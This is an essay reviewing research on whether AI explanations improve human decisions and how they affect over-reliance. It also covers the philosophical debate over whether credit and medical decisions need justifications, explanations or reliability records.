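If accuracy follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with explained advice would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without advice about 64 per cent of the time. The figure falls to between 52 and 53 per cent when the comparison is with a person given unexplained advice, and 50 per cent would mean no difference. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice itself.

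The small gain from explanations may also be partly due to bias in the studies. Haag and an assistant rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment, excluding participants after the experiment began, or selective reporting. Studies with a higher risk reported larger gains from explanations, and without the high-risk studies the gain was no longer statistically significant. Bias doesn't seem to have inflated the benefit of explained advice over no advice, since the low-risk studies reported larger gains in that comparison.

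Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (p = 0.49). The average gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The types may still differ in how well they work, since the data on counterfactuals, for instance, are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.26 to a gain of 0.21. A type may also suit one task and not another, which an average across tasks would hide.

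An earlier meta-analysis reached nearly the same estimate from far less data. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine usable articles. The average difference for explained compared with unexplained advice was 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's analysis had nearly eight times as many participants and a narrower interval, from 0.01 to 0.16.

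An experiment with neurosurgeons showed the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

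Even the small gain in Haag's average may come partly from people agreeing more often with advice that was mostly right. In an extreme case, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explained advice made people more accurate, but all the diagnostic advice in the experiment was correct, so anyone who accepted all of it would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore could not detect over-reliance, as the paper acknowledges.

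### A gain that came mostly from agreeing more often

One experiment on used-car prices appears more favourable to explanations, and its results show where the gain came from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable or too high. All had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers. For each of 16 listings, they saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers selected listings so that the model was right on 75 per cent of them.

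Some people saw only the model's overall advice. Others also saw two assessments by GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. Half of each group also received explanations in plain language.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice, explained | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
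| Overall and separate advice | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall and separate advice, explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column "appropriate reliance", because when there are only two answers, people can be right only by following right advice or overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate assessments. Averaged over both, the gain was significant (p = 0.025) on the one-sided test the researchers had chosen in advance, which can detect only an improvement. It would be borderline on a two-sided test, which can also detect harm.

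Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. But each person saw only about four listings with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real fall. The researchers estimated that the true change could be anywhere from a fall of roughly eight percentage points to a rise of about four.

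More agreement alone would have produced most of the gain. Across all listings, explanations made people follow the advice about 4.1 percentage points more often. If that increase had been equal for right and wrong advice, accuracy would have risen by

0.75 × 4.1 − 0.25 × 4.1 = 2.05 percentage points

The actual average gain was 2.9 points. The remaining 0.9 could have come from explanations helping people recognise right advice, but Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice. They conclude that the explanations made people follow the advice more often but did not help them detect errors.

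Following the model more often still improved these buyers' decisions. When people overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. A buyer who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any group was. With a less accurate model or more expert buyers, the same increase in agreement could have made decisions worse.

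Seeing the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details gave people little extra information, but it persuaded them to follow the model's advice more often when the two assessments agreed. They followed right advice 80.0 per cent of the time instead of 70.8, and overrode wrong advice 25.0 per cent of the time instead of 37.5. Seeing the assessments had no effect when they disagreed. The researchers had selected the listings so that the model was right equally often whether or not its two assessments agreed. People evidently treated the agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model and could share the same mistakes.

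An explanation can also expose a mistake to some people while making others more trusting. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, looked for both effects in a price-classification task with 200 people. Showing feature attributions directly reduced harmful advice-taking. But it also made people think the AI was more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both perceptions were associated with more harmful advice-taking. If the two effects are about equally strong, they cancel out, which could explain some of the null results in other experiments. This reading is tentative because the researchers could randomly assign explanations but not trust, so some other difference between trusting and distrustful people might account for part of the second effect.

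### When checking the advice is cheap

Accepting mistakes may be a reasonable choice for someone who has little to gain by looking for them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. A simple version of the idea is that checking is worthwhile if

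(q − r) × B > c

Here r is the chance of being right by accepting the advice unchecked, q is the chance of being right after checking, B is the value of a right answer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, checking corrects every mistake, and each right answer earns ten cents. Checking then adds two cents to the average earnings per answer. A person who would pay more than two cents to avoid the effort of checking is better off accepting the advice unchecked.

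An explanation can change this choice by lowering c. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations barely lowered it. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage. An AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal might list the ingredients, but adding up their calories is about as hard as guessing the total.

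They tested the theory in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. On an easy maze, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance, which is consistent with explanations saving more work on difficult tasks. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for right answers. In the last study, people were willing to give up more money for an explanation when the task was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

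This is the best evidence that an explanation can reduce over-reliance, because the researchers varied how hard it was to check the AI's advice while keeping the same kind of task. It also counts against the view that people are simply too lazy or too trusting to use explanations. An earlier remedy was to force people to think, for instance by making them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, this made people accept both wrong and right advice less often, and they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

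However, mazes are unusually easy to check. Someone who follows a proposed route either reaches the exit or hits a wall, so checking the explanation also checks the answer. According to Mishra and colleagues, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld hypothesize that explanations in general are most useful when people can use them to confirm or reject an answer.

Fact-checking offers a more realistic test, because people can compare a verdict with documents. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage and two documents that participants could open with one click. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an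 explanation of the model's certainty, and a third saw the verdict and percentage restated in a sentence.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this claim as false and cited a document in its explanation. According to that document, the original quotation was only about badly placed windmills, and one on a good site could pay back the energy in three years or less. A reader who found that passage in the document had a reason to think the claim was false, regardless of how the model had reached its answer.

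People used the AI's verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of nearly 38 percentage points. In the used-car experiment, the gap was only 12 or 13 points, both in the group with the least information and in the group with the most. This fits the hypothesis, since the documents were directly relevant to the claims, while a car's photographs and specifications don't settle what it is worth. But the comparison is loose because the tasks differed, and people may be more willing to say that a claim needs more research than to call a verdict wrong.

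Explanations did not significantly change reliance in the fact-checking experiment. People used wrong verdicts 35.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, 39.5 per cent with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1 per cent with an explanation of the certainty. But explanations did reduce how much people read. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of people opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups. People with explanations therefore read less and still told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well. This benefit is consistent with the cost-benefit theory, because people can use easier checking to save effort instead of catching more mistakes.

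People seem more likely to consult evidence when it is easy to access. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people followed links to outside sources, whereas 205 of the 208 participants in their own experiment opened at least one document. People who trusted the system less reported using the evidence more. However, every group in the experiment had the documents, so it can't show how much the documents improved people's decisions. A direct test would vary both whether people receive the documents and whether they receive an explanation.

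People also don't always judge evidence well. Warren and colleagues left out the documents' sources so that familiar names would not sway participants. Some then treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although a figure in an anonymous document may be wrong.

The results for clinicians who saw biased predictions are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. These clinicians could easily see from the explanation that the model was using bone density, which was irrelevant, yet this did not restore their accuracy. This is probably because a bad explanation doesn't show that the answer is wrong. A model that uses bone density may still give the right diagnosis, so the clinician has to check it against the patient's symptoms and test results. In a maze, by contrast, a route that ends at a wall is both a bad explanation and a wrong answer. The hypothesis must therefore be limited to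 explanations that help people check the answer, not just the model's reasoning.

Understanding a model's reasoning can even distract people from the case. Mishra and colleagues cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice large errors. But they also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. A contradiction is easy to notice and gives a reader some reason to doubt the conclusion, even without outside evidence. One of Warren's participants reported that reading the explanations sometimes helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic".

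For many decisions, no explanation can let people check the answer before they have to decide. The people who guessed incomes from GPT-4o's advice had no pay slip to look at, so a better-written explanation could only change how convincing the advice was. A loan officer can check part of an explanation, such as whether the applicant really missed a payment, but can't check whether the applicant would repay the loan. The lender can find that out only by granting it.

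## The proposal to ask for justification instead of explanation

An explanation rarely lets a loan officer or an applicant check whether a decision was right. Some lawyers and philosophers conclude that institutions should give people a justification instead. They disagree about how much of a model's workings can remain unknown if institutions do so.

### Justifiable AI for credit scoring

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski considers someone who has applied for credit in the European Union. The argument runs:

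1. Technical explanation grew out of the needs of AI developers and serves those needs.
2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand a decision and protect their interests.
3. Neither the raw output of an explanation method nor a bare statement that a company used AI gives them such knowledge.
4. Therefore the legal right to an explanation should include a legal justification.

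Górski cites research in which lawyers saw texts with highlights on the passages that had most influenced a program's classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlights because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. An applicant who learns that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection would probably be just as unsure what to make of that figure.

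The conclusion also assumes that a justification gives consumers knowledge they can act on. A justification does give them arguments to dispute, but "another $4,000 of income would have got you the loan" is easier to act on and contains no justification. The argument therefore shows only that raw technical output is not enough, not that a justification is the remedy.

Górski's comparison with expert witnesses is more persuasive. A Polish judge may consult an expert but cannot justify a ruling merely by writing that the expert decided the case. A bank that uses a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons for relying on it.

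### Trusting a model that nobody understands

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend a bolder conclusion:

1. Trust does not require understanding. Nobody fully understands how paracetamol relieves pain, but people have good grounds to trust it.
2. An effective explanation would have to give the motivating reasons for a decision, and post hoc methods cannot do this for a black box.
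3. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without knowing how the model works.
4. Therefore people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they cannot readily understand it.

Babic and colleagues compare this with American appeals courts. An appeals judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not try to find out what really moved the trial judge. The appeals judge may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, but only the quality of the stated reasons matters. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues make an exception for evidence of a bribe. This is a large concession, because if a bribe can undermine a ruling with sound stated reasons, the real reason sometimes matters, and someone has to decide which real reasons are bad enough to undermine a ruling.

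Another of their examples has a similar difficulty. To show that understanding does not guarantee trust, they imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donated organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would stop trusting the algorithm, but they could learn it only by finding out how the algorithm works. If it were a black box, they might go on trusting it when they shouldn't. Babic and colleagues accept that understanding an algorithm can be grounds for distrusting it, which is a good reason to want to understand it.

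Babic and colleagues also describe a queue of 100 kidney patients in which the first fifty places go to older white patients in poor health and the last fifty go to young Black patients who are otherwise in good health. They find this result hard to justify, but suggest that someone might defend it if a random draw had set the order. A fair draw would put all the white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so the hospital would need very good evidence that it had held a fair draw. A justification that appeals to a procedure works only if the institution followed that procedure.

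### Beliefs and goals

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, keeps explanation but demands less of it. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting how something will behave by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by tracing its code. Zerilli argues:

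1. People judge human decisions from explanations in terms of beliefs and goals, without examining anyone's brain.
2. A machine that takes over a person's role should meet the same standard unless there is a special reason to demand more.
3. Such explanations are short enough to understand, and people can test them by using them to predict what the machine will do.
4. Therefore they are often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified.

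Suppose a town council bans tall buildings. Residents can judge the ban once they know that the councillors believed it would protect nearby recreation areas. Similarly, people need to know only that a classifier uses snow as a sign of a wolf to reject that reason. Zerilli accepts that they need to know more when a model relies on a correlation that nobody can interpret.

Zerilli does not want to replace explanation with justification. The factors cited in the explanation must have been "in fact operative", and successful prediction is supposed to verify that they were. But prediction is weak evidence of this, because an explanation that cites race may predict a model's scores well even though race is not an input, as in Rudin's criticism of ProPublica's analysis. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable. It could alert someone to a disparity, but it would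 not identify what the model used.

The comparison with people also assumes good faith. Zerilli thinks the systems in question are too simple to have deceptive motives. But a language model's stated reasons can omit a hint that changed its answer, which misleads the reader even if the model has no motives.

### What a justification would contain and who would write it

For the invented lender that refused an applicant with a score of 1.8, a full justification might look like this:

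| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts | An income of $40,000, one missed payment, three years in the job |
| Rule or standard | The lender requires a score of 2.0, and the law allows it to use these inputs |
| Evidence of reliability | How often past borrowers with similar scores defaulted |
| Relevance of the inputs | Why a missed payment bears on future repayment |
| Limits | What would reopen the decision, such as a payment record that belongs to someone else |
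| Responsibility | The manager who approved the cut-off, and whoever supervises that manager |

Górski asks for the facts and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, joined by a chain of argument. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what institutions must record about their decisions, adds the authority behind the rule and the limits of the decision. It matches these parts to Toulmin's model, with the rule as the warrant and the authority as its backing. It also points out that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the institution never recorded. The last row comes from *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*.

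Much of this is the same for every applicant, so the lender could write it once. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* adds that an institution should defend its rules by principles people share, not by controversial claims that citizens could reasonably reject. But the lender also has to connect the general rule to this applicant. Górski cites guidelines, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, under which a company should describe how it uses a profile in a decision about the person, which is already part of an explanation. EU law also requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied, so a lender there could give a justification only in addition to an explanation.

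Babic and colleagues want people to write justifications. In their view, facts about the world cannot determine which moral principle to apply. Neither can majority preference, since slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it. They would not require a justification for every output. High-frequency trading programs would not need one, but patients competing for scarce care might have a right to one. In many cases between these, people could request one, much as they would file an appeal.

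Górski suggests that language models could draft the justification from the case file and the output of explanation methods. Because such models can invent facts, Górski would add logical rules that encode expert knowledge of how the scoring system works. The rules might prevent factual errors, but a model instructed to justify a refusal will generate reasons to refuse, and it could easily include a sound reason that played no part in the decision.

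### A good reason for a refusal with a bad cause

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, object to developers presenting reasons of this kind as explanations. They criticise developers who show pictures highlighting what a person would look at, implying that the model can therefore be trusted. An explanation should instead help people decide whether to trust the model, and may give them reasons not to. They agree that people often don't know their own reasons, but deny that this excuses a lower standard for software.

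A lender that clearly labelled its letter a justification would avoid this confusion, but the applicant still wouldn't know what had decided the case. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) says that someone who asks why a company rejected a credit card application wants reasons and not just causes. This supports the demand for justification. But Müller adds that people who work with an opaque system may be unable to give a justification. If they don't know which criteria the system used, they can't rule out that it used the wrong ones.

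Suppose another lender has a policy of refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of their income, and has good evidence that such borrowers often default. A neural network makes the actual decisions. It turns down a woman from the east side of the city whose payments take up 45 per cent of her income. A reviewer then changes one entry at a time:

| Application | Debt payments | Address | Decision |
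|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 45% | East side | Refuse |
| Lower debts | 30% | East side | Refuse |
| Different address | 45% | West side | Approve |

Her address made the difference, and in this city address is closely correlated with ethnicity. The lender's staff, who haven't seen these tests, write to tell her that her debts exceed the limit.

The letter is accurate about her debts and about the policy, and the policy is sensible. But the lender wronged her by holding her to a standard that it does not apply to people with the same debts on the other side of the city, whom it approves. One could argue that she lost nothing she was entitled to, since she would not have got the loan under the policy either, but the policy's soundness does not answer her complaint. In Knoks and Slavkovik's terms, the lender may have done the right thing without getting things right. The letter also does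 further harm, because if she spends two years reducing her debts to 30 per cent, the network will refuse her again.

Her complaint would be weaker if the lender checked the 40 per cent limit for everyone before running the network. West-side applicants with her debts would then fail too, and the limit alone would account for her refusal. The network would still be discriminatory, but it would not have caused her refusal. The same letter can therefore be an adequate answer or conceal discrimination, depending on how the lender reached the decision.

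Babic and colleagues could reply that a justification has to cover the pattern of decisions as well as the single case, so comparing neighbourhoods might expose the problem. They discuss a policy of treating the sickest flu patients first, under which Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to go without treatment. The policy may still be defensible if white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital more often fails to recognise illness in Black patients. Someone has to investigate how the decisions came about to tell which is true.

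Such an investigation doesn't require understanding the network's internal workings. The reviewer's test of the address is the kind of counterfactual test that *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes. It doesn't reveal everything the network used, but it shows whether the address changed the decision, which is what matters most to this applicant. Babic and colleagues are right that a complete account of a large network may be unavailable, but a reviewer may still be able to find out whether a particular bad reason made the difference.

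### A record of reliability

A different view is that people can rely on a system without any explanation of its particular decisions. Babic and colleagues take their point about medicines from the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that trust in a drug depends less on knowing how it works than on how institutions test and oversee it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a similar idea for computer simulations, which involve too many steps for any person to check. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

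- **Verification and validation:** tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** a comparison of different models to see whether they give the same result.
- **History:** past successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists' judgement, which they consider a weak source on its own.

Each source must itself be reliable, and they leave open where this chain of support ends.

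Past accuracy alone is therefore not quite enough. Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*, writing that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". Durán's example is a neural network from 2016 that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, by Durán's figure with about 95 per cent accuracy. Durán argues that this still gave nobody a justification for believing that a person was a criminal, because a face is not evidence of crime. By this standard, the relevance of the inputs also matters, which brings the view closer to the demand for justification.

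Even if a system really is reliable, we can conclude little from that about whether its decision about one person is correct. Durán and Formanek borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup, so its next cup is more likely to be good. Tomorrow's cup could still be bad, because the claim is only about probability.

The probability of being right can also be much lower for one kind of result than for the system as a whole. Suppose the face classifier really did classify 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else correctly, and that one person in 100 was a criminal. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 16 per cent of the people it flagged would be criminals.

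A lender also can't learn much from its records about its mistaken refusals, because people who don't get a loan never have the chance to repay it. Its overall record may be excellent but lack most of the data that matters to a refused applicant, who has nothing specific to dispute either. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper that applies computational reliabilism to medicine and similarly concludes that doctors may believe a reliable system's recommendation but should not follow it without further assessment.

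### What giving reasons is for

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: making decisions better and fairer, helping people challenge them, respecting the people involved as autonomous agents, and strengthening the decision maker's authority. They argue that machine-generated explanations for the public serve only the last purpose well. Having to publish reasons may lead a judge to slow down and reconsider, but it has no such effect on an algorithm.

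A written justification can improve decisions if people prepare it early enough. A manager who has to defend a network's use of addresses before the lender adopts the network may decide to remove them. Babic and colleagues similarly think that justifications give society a chance to stop and think, even if the machine doesn't need one. A letter that staff write after each refusal is less likely to have this effect. Testing for reliability can also improve a system, but it may miss an unfair rule that predicts well.

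The operative reason is usually more useful for challenging a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) observes that people challenge a reason by disputing its validity or by pointing to other reasons that override it. To do this with an algorithm, they need to know which facts the model treated as sufficient for its decision. The woman on the east side could completely refute the lender's claim about her debts and still not get the loan. But the operative reason isn't enough, because she also needs a standard by which using her address was wrong.

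Babic and colleagues think that a patient who doesn't get treatment deserves a morally sensible account of why, even if it changes nothing. They add that an account is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. Respect for the patient seems to require both honesty and a reason she can assess. A record of reliability offers her little here, since it covers her only as one case among many.

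All three can strengthen the lender's authority, and so can a false account. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that justifications can merely placate people and suppress criticism. They say we may wish to reconsider justifications if this is the best argument for having them.

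### Whether the reason given must be the reason that operated

Everyone in this debate agrees that describing a bad decision accurately does not make it a good one. They disagree about whether a good reason is enough if it played no part in the decision. Freiesleben and König require an explanation to be faithful to the process that produced the decision. Zerilli also wants the factors that produced it, but accepts a simplified account if it predicts well. Babic and colleagues think normative reasons are enough, except in cases like the bribe, and Górski treats justification as separate from the process of reaching the result. Durán and Formanek hold that belief in a result can be justified without identifying the reason for that result.

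The answer depends partly on what the lender claims. "Refusing people with debts like yours is sound policy" can be true whatever the network did, but "We refused you because of your debts" is true only if the debts made the difference. The woman on the east side needs to know whether they did before she spends two years paying them off.
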